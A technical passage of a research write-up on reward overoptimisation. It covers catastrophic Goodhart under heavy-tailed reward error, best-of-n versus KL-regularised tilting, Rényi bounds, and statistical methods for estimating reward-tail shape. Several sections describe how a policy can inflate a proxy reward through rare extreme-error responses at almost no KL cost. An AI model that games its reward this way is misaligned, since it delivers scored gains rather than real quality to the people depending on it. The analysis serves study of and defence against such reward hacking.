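A related theorem, the Gibbs conditioning principle, applies to individual tokens. When we condition many independent, identically distributed variables on a high average, the distribution of any one of them converges in KL to an exponential tilt (*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, 2022). A single token from a thresholded response is therefore hard to distinguish from one drawn from the tilted policy.

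This depends on no single token affecting the score too much. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) treats variables with different distributions and gives a counterexample with normal ones. If their variances have a finite sum, the first variable keeps a fixed share of the total variance however many others are added. Conditioning on the sum then narrows the first variable's distribution, which tilting never does to a normal variable. The same problem would arise for a response whose score depends mainly on its final answer.

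The argument also fails when token rewards are heavy-tailed. A very large sum of such rewards is usually due to one enormous term, so adding more tokens doesn't make the tail lighter.

A reward model usually reads the whole text and returns one number, which need not be a sum of token scores. Consider responses of 200 independent tokens, each good or bad with probability 1/2. Let a be the share of good tokens minus the share of bad ones, and let the reward be 200a³, which stays low until nearly all the tokens are good. This reward is bounded and rises with the number of good tokens, so best-of-n chooses the same response as it would under an additive reward that counts good tokens.

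- Best-of-60,000 has a KL of 10 nats. Its responses typically have about 65% good tokens, and their mean reward is about 5.5.
- The tilt with a KL of 10 nats draws about 9% of its responses from a group with about 97% good tokens. The rest look like the base policy's, and the mean reward is about 15.

The policies are about 6.5 nats apart. At 0.05 nats per token, the distance between them approaches about 0.03 nats per token as responses get longer, rather than zero. Independent tokens and a bounded reward are therefore not enough to make the per-token distance vanish without additivity.

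### How a policy can raise the reward at almost no KL

The failure results build on the previous section's observation that, under a heavy tail, occasionally producing extreme scores adds little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues extend this to any heavy tail. They scale up the probabilities of all responses scoring above a high level t by the same factor, so that they total c/t for some constant c, and scale down the rest. This raises the mean reward by roughly c or more at a KL divergence of at most c · I(t)/t, which goes to zero as t grows.

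With the power law S(t) = t⁻³ for t above 1, the base policy's mean is 1.5. Setting c = 10 and t = 10,000 moves one response in a thousand into the tail above 10,000. This raises the mean by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the base policy.

Because a language model's reward depends only on the finished text, one can choose new probabilities for whole responses and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce them.

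Suppose the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. If V is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the base policy has nearly the same mean V as the base policy. But if X is heavy-tailed, such a policy can still have an arbitrarily high mean U. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

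Their theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and KL both grow without limit under a fixed penalty, in which case quality might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL near a target. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme increases that reward more than keeping ordinary responses good does.

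### Quality when the error is independent

Kwa and colleagues also claim that tilting raises quality without limit as β goes to zero if V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper bound. This is true under two further conditions, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. The proof splits responses at the median proxy reward and bounds the mean of V from below by half its mean in the lower group plus half its overall mean. It then assumes that the overall mean is infinite in the limit, which is the claim being proved.

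The proof also never uses independence, and the theorem's statement omits it, though the paper's discussion lists it as a requirement. Independence is essential because if X = −2V, X and V can both be light-tailed, but U = −V, so optimising U makes true quality V worse.

If V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent under the tilt, because the tilt multiplies the probability of each pair (V, X) by exp(λV) · exp(λX), up to a constant. The factor for X cancels from the distribution of V, so quality has the same distribution as if the developer had tilted on V directly with the same λ. As λ grows, nearly all the probability moves above any fixed value of V, so the mean of V rises without limit.

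This requires M(λ) to be finite for every λ, which light tails don't guarantee. For example, if V is standard normal and X is exponential, the tilt exists only for β above 1. As β falls towards 1, the mean of V approaches 1 while the mean of X goes to infinity, so nearly all of the proxy gain is error.

Kwa and colleagues prove two results about thresholding when V and X are independent. As the threshold rises, mean quality returns to its base value if X has a somewhat more regular kind of heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter tail. Mean quality instead grows without limit if V has no upper bound and S_X(t + 1)/S_X(t) goes to zero as t grows, where S_X is the tail function of X.

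Both results can be understood from how thresholding reweights V. A response with quality v passes the threshold if its error exceeds t − v, so thresholding multiplies the probability of v by S_X(t − v). For v small compared with t, this factor is roughly S_X(t) · exp(v · I_X′(t)), where I_X = −log S_X. Thresholding therefore approximately applies an exponential tilt of strength I_X′(t) to the distribution of V. The table applies this to a standard normal V.

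| Error X | Slope of its tail cost at t | Mean quality under thresholding as t rises | Mean quality under tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | About t | Grows without limit | Grows without limit as β → 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 as β falls to 1 |
| Tail exp(−√t) | 1/(2√t) | Returns to 0 | No tilt exists |

The effect of optimisation depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to that of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which form holds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful. A heavy-tailed proxy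 is therefore not always a bad sign. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If a developer capped its profits to make the reward's tail lighter, the agent would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

They also simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. With normal error, quality rose throughout. They then paired each quality distribution with three heavier-tailed error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1: lognormal, and t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. In five of these six combinations, quality rose at first and began to fall when n was around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest n. With Lévy-distributed error, which has a much heavier tail, quality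 never rose significantly above its starting point. So although the theorem concerns ever higher thresholds, the decline it describes can begin at values of n that developers use, and best-of-n may improve quality considerably before then.

### Does best-of-n escape the problem?

Zhang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart even when rewards are heavy-tailed. Their argument uses the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is the logarithm of the average of (π/π₀)^(α−1) under π, divided by α − 1. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, but higher orders penalise large probability ratios much more.

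The previous section described a policy that draws one response in 10,000 from scores with a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its KL is about 0.1 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 982. Best-of-n never multiplies a probability by more than n, so its Rényi divergence is at most log n at every order. For n = 1,000, its divergence of order 2 is 6.2, close to its KL of 5.9.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward's tail is no heavier than exp(−t^θ), up to scale, a policy with Rényi divergence D raises the mean reward by at most a(D + b)^(1/θ) + c, where a, b and c are constants. This applies to best-of-n and to training with a Rényi constraint instead of a KL constraint. The bound shows how fast the reward can grow with D but is a poor estimate of the size of the gain. For example, when S(t) = exp(−√t), best-of-1,000 raises the mean reward by about 56, while the bound at Rényi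 order 2 is over 900.

Under a Rényi constraint of order α, the optimum usually multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by a constant times (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) if r exceeds a level t, and by zero otherwise. At order 2, this multiplier is proportional to the excess over t. As α grows, the exponent goes to zero and the multiplier becomes the same for all responses above t, which is thresholding. Rényi constraints therefore provide a range of methods between tilting and thresholding.

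These bounds concern the proxy reward at a fixed budget, whereas the result of Kwa and colleagues concerns true quality as the threshold goes to infinity. Both can hold for the same policy. Let true quality V be standard normal, and let the error X be independent of V with tail exp(−√t). At 5 nats, thresholding gives a finite mean proxy reward, as Zhang and colleagues' bound requires. But the threshold is near 25, where the negative log of the error's tail, √t, has slope 0.1, so quality rises by only about 0.1. Optimising quality directly with the same 5 nats would raise it by 3.2.

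Tilting does even worse here. In the first section's example with a cap at 10,000, the tilt with a KL of 5 nats reached a mean reward of around 500, compared with 37 for thresholding. The tilt's λ is near 0.01, so it raises quality by only about 0.01. Best-of-n doesn't inflate the proxy as extremely as tilting does, but most of its gain is still error.

Best-of-n and KL-regularised reinforcement learning can push mean quality below the base policy's only if the error depends on quality. When the error is independent, a higher quality V always makes a high reward U more likely.

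### Light tails guarantee little without independence

Independence cannot be replaced with the weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the quality V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. Both are light-tailed and the proxy U is unbiased, but a very high U almost always comes from a large error on a response of middling quality. This is because a quality of t has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2), while an error of that size on a middling response has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/8).

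Mean quality tends to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as they state, because among the middling responses those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass. The counterexample still works, since quality stays bounded, whereas under independence it would grow without bound. Moving the noisy interval to between −2 and −1 makes the limit −1, so the developer ends up with worse responses than the base policy's. Tilting leads to the same limits in both versions. A sample of proxy scores would show a light tail, so the developer would get no warning from it.

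Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* that when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect. If the effect includes what happens to mean quality, the case X = −2V shows that this can't hold for every kind of dependence.

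Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues found that optimising a proxy too hard lowers the gold score. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared light-tailed, and light-tailed independent error shouldn't cause such a decline. They suggest that the responses with the largest errors may also have features that people dislike. They leave open the possibility that stronger searches would uncover heavy tails in the open models, or that the error in Gao and colleagues' reward models was heavy-tailed.

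## Statistical methods: estimating the shape of a reward tail from samples

Best-of-n and tilting can diverge when I(t), the negative log of the probability that a score exceeds t, has a bulge or when the MGF is infinite. Both conditions depend on the shape of the tail. The simplest way to estimate I(t) is to count how many of n sampled scores lie above t. If i of them do, the estimate is log(n/i), which can't exceed log n. Statisticians have several methods for describing the shape of the curve up to that point, many of them developed for data such as floods and insurance losses. Those quantities have a natural zero and rewards usually don't, so some of the standard methods give wrong results on rewards.

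### Quantile plots

An exponential quantile plot shows the i-th largest score against log((n + 1)/i). The horizontal axis estimates I(r) = −log P(R ≥ r), so the plot is an estimate of the graph of I with its axes swapped. An exponential tail gives a straight line whose slope is the reward gained per nat. If the plot flattens towards the right, the tail is log-concave, and if it steepens, I is concave over that range.

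A normal quantile plot instead uses a horizontal axis showing the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability i/(n + 1). Normal rewards give a straight line, and an upward bend means the tail is heavier than normal. The bend doesn't establish that the MGF is infinite for every λ > 0, because an exponential tail also bends upwards and its MGF is finite for small λ.

Both plots are least reliable at the right-hand end. The true negative log tail probability at the largest score has a standard deviation of 1.28 nats, however large the sample. For the i-th largest score, the standard deviation is about 1/√i, or 0.1 nats for the hundredth. Neighbouring points also share most of their error, so the last dozen can all fall on the same side of the line even when the tail is exactly exponential.

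### The generalised Pareto law and the choice of threshold

A more formal approach keeps only the scores above a threshold u and fits a distribution to their excesses over u. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto law, under which an excess is larger than y with probability

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the extreme-value index. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail (S(t) = t⁻³ has ξ = 1/3), and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies the choice. For a large class of distributions, as Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, explain, the excesses approach this law with a fixed ξ as u rises towards the top of the range.

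The mean-excess plot is a graphical check on the fit. It shows the average excess over u against u, and under a generalised Pareto law with ξ below 1 it is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The plot also gives the mean reward of thresholding at u, which is u plus the mean excess. The mean excess falls for a normal tail and stays flat for an exponential tail. For S(t) = exp(−√t), the mean excess is 2√u + 2, which rises more slowly as u grows but looks straight over a short range. Between u = 16 and u = 36 it rises from 10 to 14. A reader of the plot would take this slope of 0.2 for a power law with ξ = 1/6.

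The plot fails when ξ is 1 or more, because the mean is then infinite. Ghosh and Resnick prove that in this case the plot converges to a random curve, so a second sample from the same distribution would give a different picture. For ξ between 1/2 and 1 the plot converges to a fixed limit, but *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) notes that its errors do not become normally distributed as the sample grows, so ordinary error bars are unreliable.

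Most users fit ξ and σ by maximum likelihood. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the threshold but does not change the excesses, so the fitted ξ stays the same. The threshold u is hard to choose because a low one includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the law need not hold, and a high one leaves few scores to fit. The standard precaution is to refit over a range of thresholds and check whether ξ is stable.

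Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives examples of how estimates of the shape parameter ξ can mislead when the sample is small or the result depends on one threshold. The scores were toxicity ratings of completions from four open-weight language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 scores above the threshold, adding noise to one model's input embeddings seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so the test did not reveal that the sample was too small. Later, at one of five thresholds, a difference in ξ between two of the models met every criterion except the check of neighbouring thresholds, where it disappeared.

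The ratings were also probabilities. A distribution bounded above by 1 can't have a positive ξ, yet fits to the top 5% gave values from 0.91 to 1.21. For one model, the fit to the top 1% gave −1.01, because many scores had piled up just below 1. Zhou replaced each probability p with log(p/(1 − p)), got values between −0.18 and 0 at the top 1%, and concluded that the true tails are light. That is correct for the transformed scores, but an increasing transformation changes the tilt, so the fit can't be used to predict the effect of tilting on the probabilities themselves.

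### The Hill estimator and the arbitrary zero

The Hill estimator is older and simpler. It sorts the scores as X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ … and estimates ξ as the average of log(Xᵢ/Xₖ₊₁) over the k largest. For an exact power law, these log-ratios behave like exponential variables with mean ξ. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which a larger k reduces the variance, which is about ξ²/k, but increases the bias.

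The Hill estimator assumes that ξ is positive. It averages numbers that are never negative, so it returns a positive value on any data. Results in Gardes and Girard (2011), *Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators*, imply that for a tail like exp(−t^θ), the Hill estimate is close to 1/(θ log(n/k)). This goes to zero too slowly for any feasible sample to get near it. On the top 1% of standard normal data, the estimate centres on 0.13. With 10,000 samples its standard error is about 0.013, so it is ten standard errors above zero even though the true index is zero. On the top 1% of an exponential distribution the value is 0.18, and for exp(−√t) it is 0.37.

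The estimate also depends on where zero falls on the score scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither the training loss nor the tilt, but it does change the ratios in Hill's formula. Adding 10 to the same normal rewards lowers the estimate from 0.13 to 0.027, and subtracting 2 raises it to 0.62. Subtracting 3 makes the 1% threshold negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

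Hsu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by applying Hill's idea to the gap between a reward and its maximum of 1. For each prompt separately, they model the probability of a gap below u as u^(1/κ). The maximum replaces the arbitrary zero as the reference point, so the result depends on how the rewards are scaled to reach 1. Their κ equals −ξ in the generalised Pareto law, so the prompts they class as most heavy-tailed have the most negative extreme-value index.

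Another variant suits developers who kept only the winning score from each best-of-n run. Neves and Xu (2025), in *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, apply the Hill formula to the largest of these maxima and find that the result depends little on the block size, which here is n. They too assume a positive index, so their method can estimate the index of a power-law tail but can't establish that the tail follows a power law.

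### Why an index of zero settles nothing

If the true ξ is positive, the MGF is infinite at every positive λ. If ξ is negative, rewards have a maximum, so the MGF is finite at every positive λ. If ξ is zero, the MGF can be finite or infinite. Asmussen names power laws, the lognormal and tails like exp(−c·t^β) with β below 1 as the main examples of heavy tails. Of these, only the power laws have ξ > 0. The lognormal and exp(−√t) have ξ = 0, and so do the normal and the exponential.

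de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, gives a still heavier example. Write q(y) for the score whose tail cost is y, which a response exceeds with probability e⁻ʸ. If q(y) = exp(y/log(y + 1) − 1), the tail is heavier than any lognormal, and ξ is still zero. *Large deviations of means of heavy-tailed random variables with finite moments* calls the region between light tails and power laws rich but relatively little understood. A perfect estimate of the limiting index could therefore leave the MGF question open.

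An exponential tail fit (ξ = 0) also extrapolates poorly for a normal reward. With a standard normal, scores in the top 1% exceed the 1% threshold by 0.34 on average. An exponential fitted above that threshold puts the one-in-100-million score at 7.0, but the true value is 5.6. de Valk proves that for the normal distribution, this kind of error does not vanish as the threshold rises if the target score becomes correspondingly rarer.

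The value of ξ at a finite threshold is more useful than its limit. The generalised Pareto law that matches the slope and curvature of the tail cost at t has

ξ(t) = d/dt [1/I′(t)] = −I″(t)/I′(t)².

Its sign is the opposite of the sign of I″. A negative value means that the tail cost is convex at t, which favours agreement between thresholding and tilting, and a positive value means that it is bending the other way, as it does in a bulge. For S(t) = exp(−t^θ), I′(t) is θt^(θ−1), and the formula gives

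ξ(t) = (1 − θ)/(θ·I(t)).

This is negative for θ above 1, zero for the exponential and positive for θ below 1. Its magnitude shrinks in proportion to 1/I(t), so its sign is harder to detect further into the tail. The table gives ξ(t) at three levels of rarity.

| Reward tail | ξ(t) at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a million | Limit | MGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0 | Finite for every λ |
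| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finite for λ below 1 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 | Infinite |
| Lognormal | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 | Infinite |
| t⁻³ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1/3 | Infinite |

A fit to 100 scores would often fail to separate the last three rows, but that hardly matters, because tilting is undefined for all three. The sign of ξ(t) alone does not determine whether the MGF is finite. A gamma distribution with shape 1/2 and scale 1 has ξ(t) of about +0.02 at the one-in-100 level, but its MGF is finite for λ below 1, because the slope of its negative log tail probability approaches 1. One can also try to estimate the MGF directly at the λ in use, but that has its own difficulties.

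### Estimating the Weibull exponent

Suppose the tail is like exp(−t^θ), perhaps multiplied by slowly changing factors in the scale of t. Then q(y) grows roughly like y^(1/θ), and estimating θ settles the matter except near θ = 1. Gardes and Girard study estimators of 1/θ that divide the Hill estimate by the value it would have for a standard exponential. One version is

Σ log(Xᵢ/Xₖ₊₁) / Σ [log log(n/i) − log log(n/k)],

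with both sums over the k largest scores. Its standard error is a fraction 1/√k of 1/θ itself. By this formula, telling θ = 1/2 from θ = 1 at two standard errors takes only 16 scores above the threshold.

The method needs so few scores because it assumes that one exponent describes the whole curve from zero up to the threshold and beyond. The estimate therefore depends on the distance from zero to the threshold, which is arbitrary for rewards. On the top 1% of standard normal rewards, this kind of estimate centres on θ = 1.4, which is below the true value of 2 but still on the correct side of 1. Adding 10 to the rewards moves the estimate to 6.8, and subtracting 2 moves it to 0.29, which would count as very heavy-tailed. Even the common practice of shifting the scores to a mean of zero distorts the estimate. An exponential tail, whose true exponent is 1, then gives θ ≈ 0.81.

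The estimate is biased even when the reward has a natural zero. For a gamma distribution with shape 1/2, Gardes and Girard's expansion implies that using the top 1% of samples overestimates 1/θ by about 0.17, so the estimate of θ is about 0.86 when the true value is 1. They compare three versions of the divisor, and none is best for every distribution.

One of de Valk's conditions suggests a better method for rewards. Under his generalised Weibull limit, differences between quantiles have a regular form, and adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. Suppose we estimate the scores exceeded by one response in 10, one in 100 and one in 10,000, which correspond to negative log probabilities of 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 nats. For a tail like exp(−t^θ), the gap between the second and third scores is 2^(1/θ) times the gap between the first and second. This ratio is 1.33 for normal rewards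 (slightly below the limiting value of 1.41), 2 for exponential ones, 4 for exp(−√t) and 4.7 for the lognormal.

This ratio is meaningful even if the tail isn't Weibull. The upper gap covers twice as many nats as the lower one, so a ratio above 2 means that reward per nat is higher further out. The middle point then lies above the chord between the other two, so the tail cost can't be convex. With 100,000 responses, only about ten exceed the highest level, which makes its tail cost uncertain by about 0.3 nats. For an exponential tail, the ratio would be about 2 ± 0.14, which is far enough from 1.33 and 4 to distinguish it from both. The ratio can't show a change of shape within either gap or above the highest level.

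de Valk's own estimator also uses three quantiles with tail costs in geometric progression, but it takes their logarithms first. This lets it cover a wider range of tails on one scale, where all Weibull-type tails have index 0, the lognormal has 1/2 and power laws have 1. A positive index on this scale implies an infinite MGF, so it separates some of the cases that ξ = 0 lumps together. At index 0, as *Approximation and estimation of very small probabilities of multivariate extreme events* (2015) shows, the condition can reduce to the ordinary Weibull limit, and θ remains to be estimated. The logarithms bring back the dependence on the zero point. *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020) describes a later estimator by de Valk and Cai as a modified Hill estimator that has a finite-sample bias and needs a large sample when values can be negative.

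### Testing for log-concavity

Asmussen and Lehtomaa proposed a test in 2017 to distinguish log-concave tails from heavy ones. It takes pairs of independent positive values X and Y whose sum exceeds some large d, and computes the ratio |X − Y|/(X + Y). The ratio is close to 1 when one value makes up most of the sum, and close to 0 when the two contribute about equally. Its mean is 1/2 for an exponential distribution at every d, at most 1/2 when the density is log-concave, and at least 1/2 when the logarithm of the density is convex. For power laws with a finite mean, lognormals and exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1, the mean tends to 1 as d grows.

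The original estimator splits the sample into random pairs, so different pairings of the same data give different curves. In *A gamma tail statistic and its asymptotics*, Iwashita and Klar (2023) average over all possible pairs instead. For exponential data, random pairing needs about two and a half times as many samples as averaging over all pairs to reach the same precision.

They also prove that the mean ratio is constant in d only for gamma distributions. It is 0.246 at every d for shape 5, and 0.798 for shape 1/5. Every gamma distribution has a finite MGF for small λ, so even a ratio of 0.798, which looks like clear evidence of a heavy tail, can come from a light-tailed distribution. Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, shows that a single value can dominate large sums even for a light-tailed distribution, although this normally happens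 only with heavy tails. The test therefore gives evidence about the curvature of the log-density, and only indirectly about the MGF.

Rewards can be negative, and adding a constant to them lowers the ratio. We can avoid both problems by applying the test to excesses over a threshold, because a log-concave density stays log-concave when we cut off its lower part. But the signal is then weak. For exp(−√t) above a threshold at 4 nats, the mean ratio over all pairs is about 0.525, compared with 0.5 for an exponential. The standard error with 100 excesses is also about 0.025, so about 400 excesses are needed for the difference to reach two standard errors.

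### How many samples it takes to see the shape

The same comparison shows what a generalised Pareto fit requires. At a threshold with tail cost I, exp(−√t) has ξ(t) = 1/I and the exponential has zero. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error is (1 + 1/I)/√k. Setting 1/I equal to two standard errors gives k = 4(I + 1)², and getting that many scores above the threshold takes

n = 4(I + 1)²·e^I

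responses. With the threshold at 4 nats, this is 100 scores above it and about 5,500 responses. At 7 nats it is 256 scores and about 280,000 responses. Most of the increase comes from the factor e^I, because high scores are rarer, and the rest from the shrinking difference between the two tails.

These figures are too low. The formula gives ξ(t) at the threshold, but the fit uses all the scores above it, where ξ(t) is smaller. Given unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood fit to exp(−√t) would return about 0.18 at 4 nats instead of 0.25, and 0.115 at 7 nats instead of 0.143. This raises the requirements to about 9,500 and 410,000 responses. If the true difference is exactly two standard errors, a test with a two-standard-error cutoff detects it only half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many responses. Zhou uses the 80% standard to compare two fitted indices, and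 finds that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each index.

A threshold at 4 nats corresponds roughly to best-of-55, and one at 7 nats to best-of-1,100. With ten or twenty thousand responses per prompt, a developer can hope to measure the curvature of the tail around best-of-55. Measuring it around best-of-1,100 would take more than half a million responses per prompt.

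Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of samples needed, as with the Weibull estimators. Ahn and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to estimate a tail probability p to within a given percentage. If the distribution belongs to a known family (normal, exponential or Pareto), the number grows at most like the square of log(1/p), whereas counting needs a number proportional to 1/p. But if one assumes only a generalised Pareto law with positive ξ, and estimates its parameters by widely used methods, they find that counting needs fewer samples for probabilities down to about one in a million, and they recommend it in that range.

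Their standard of accuracy is stricter than a comparison of best-of-n and tilting needs. They estimate that measuring S(t) to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 480/p samples. A 10% error in S(t) is an error of about 0.1 nats in I(t), whereas a bulge of several nats would be visible in much rougher counts. With 16 scores above t, two standard errors in I(t) are about half a nat. An exponential quantile plot is therefore enough to detect large departures from convexity inside the sampled range, and ξ mainly helps with slight curvature.

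### Drawing the samples

Tilting reweights the responses to each prompt separately, so the relevant tail is that of a single prompt's rewards. Pooling scores from many prompts can create a heavy tail that no single prompt has. Suppose the rewards for every prompt are normal with mean zero, but the standard deviation differs between prompts. If the variances follow an exponential distribution, the pooled rewards have an exponential tail. If the reciprocals of the variances follow a gamma distribution, the pooled rewards follow a Student t-distribution, which has a power-law tail and a positive ξ. More data would bring the estimate closer to that positive ξ, even though the tilt exists for every β on every prompt. Zhou's fits use one completion for each of 30,000 prompts, so they describe variation between prompts as well as between responses.

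Pooling can also hide a heavy tail if the few prompts that have one contribute too few samples to reveal it. Standardising each prompt's scores before pooling removes the differences in spread, but it needs many samples per prompt because none of m scores can lie more than (m − 1)/√m sample standard deviations above their mean. For m = 16, no standardised score can exceed 3.75, however heavy the reward's tail is.

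It is better to fit each prompt separately and then look at the distribution of the fitted values of ξ. With 100 scores above the threshold on each prompt, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1 for an exponential tail. If 100 prompts all had exponential tails, about 16 would have a fitted ξ above 0.1 by chance, and two or three above 0.2. Only counts higher than these are evidence that some prompts have heavier tails. The average ξ over all 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.01, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the fits share.

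Reward models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so many different responses can receive the same score. These ties create steps in the quantile plot, which can distort the shape estimated by a method that assumes continuous data. The easiest remedy is to compute the scores at higher precision. Repeated responses should stay in the sample, because ten copies of the same text from the base policy are ten separate draws, and removing nine would bias the estimate of S(t). When a single short answer holds much of the probability near the top of the reward range, a smooth tail law is the wrong model, and it is safer to estimate S(t) by counting samples.

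A limit on response length changes the base policy because it cuts some responses off mid-sentence, and the reward model scores the truncated text. If longer responses tend to score higher, the limit can also create an apparent maximum reward. The samples should therefore have the same length limit as the optimised policy will have, and it is worth checking how many of the highest-scoring responses were truncated. It also helps to read the highest-scoring responses. When Zhou scored completions by how improbable they were under another language model, the generalised Pareto law fitted none of the models' tails. The highest-scoring completions included fragments of website code and leftover end markers, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text.

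The decoding settings matter for the same reason. Raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, changes how often every response occurs and so changes the whole tail. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can remove most of the original distribution. If it discards tokens with a total probability of 2% at each step, it can produce only about one in 24,000 of the 500-token responses that the full model would write. The truncated sampler then has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the full model before any optimisation. If a training run measures its KL penalty against the full model at temperature 1, samples for predicting its behaviour should come from that distribution. If best-of-n draws its candidates with top-p sampling, the two methods start from different base policies, and a tail fitted to samples from one may not describe the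 other.

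## Statistical methods: checking whether tilting is well defined at a given KL coefficient

A finite sample average of exp(λr) over n responses from the base policy does not show that the tilt exists, because an average of n finite numbers is always finite, even when the true average M(λ) is infinite. For rewards with the tail exp(−√t), M(λ) is infinite at every positive λ. Yet at λ = 0.1, a typical sample of 10,000 such rewards gives plausible values for the estimate M̂(λ) (about 3), the tilted mean reward (about 45) and the KL (about 3.4 nats).

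### When one response dominates the average

As λ grows, the largest reward in the sample, r_max, contributes more and more of the sum. Eventually M̂(λ) is close to exp(λ·r_max)/n, so log M̂(λ) is close to λ·r_max − log n, a straight line with slope r_max. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, call this the linearisation effect. The slope of log M̂(λ) is the estimated mean reward under the tilt, so this estimate levels off at r_max. If rewards are unbounded, the line is an artefact of the finite sample, and a new sample would give a different one.

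For normal rewards with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean by λσ standard deviations, while the largest of n sampled rewards lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the original mean. The estimate can match the true function only while the sample includes rewards near the tilted mean, so it breaks down near λσ = √(2 log n), which is 4.29 for 10,000 samples.

For other tails, the break changes differently with the number of samples, n. Rohwer and colleagues find that it grows like (log n)^(1−1/θ) when the tail falls like exp(−t^θ) with θ above 1. For an exponential tail, it stays at the rate of the exponential regardless of n, and for a power law it is effectively at zero. When the reward was 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, 20 samples gave accurate estimates at every λ. The finite maximum helps here only because the responses that reach it are common.

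The usual standard errors are reliable only up to about half the λ at which the estimate itself breaks down, because the variance of exp(λr) depends on M(2λ). For normal rewards, the KL grows with λ², so this limit is at about a quarter of the KL at which the estimate breaks down.

If the reward distribution is unknown, one can look for the break by splitting the sample into blocks and estimating the tilted mean reward in each. The scatter between blocks rises steeply as λ approaches the break, then levels off because each block's estimate is then just its largest reward. *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (2023) uses the onset of linearisation in this way for measurements of work and heat. At λ = −6, the estimate for work converged but the estimate for heat did not. The break comes earlier in a block than in the full sample because a block is smaller.

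### Why n samples reach at most about log n nats

The estimated tilt gives response i of the n sampled responses the weight wᵢ = exp(λrᵢ)/Σexp(λrⱼ). Its KL from equal weights is Σ wᵢ log(n·wᵢ), which can't exceed log n and approaches it as one response takes all the weight. A sample of 5,000 therefore can't represent a tilt with a KL above 8.5 nats, and the limits for 16,000 and 30,000 are 9.7 and 10.3. The break for normal rewards is consistent with this limit, because the true tilt has a KL of λ²σ²/2, which equals log n when λσ = √(2 log n).

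Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a more general result about importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, as we do here. It takes roughly exp(KL) samples if the log-ratio of the two distributions doesn't vary much under the target distribution. If the log-ratio's typical variation is s, the required number lies between about exp(KL − s) and exp(KL + s), up to constants multiplying s. For a tilt, s is λ times the standard deviation of the tilted rewards. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the result applies even when the estimator has an infinite mean-square error.

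s is often large at the KLs that matter for language models. For standard normal rewards with λ = 3, the KL is 4.5 nats and s is 3. The exp(KL) rule gives 90 samples, but the largest of 90 rewards is usually around 2.3, and about three-quarters of tilted responses score higher than that. Even with 10,000 samples, 24% of tilted responses score above 3.72, which one base-policy response in 10,000 exceeds.

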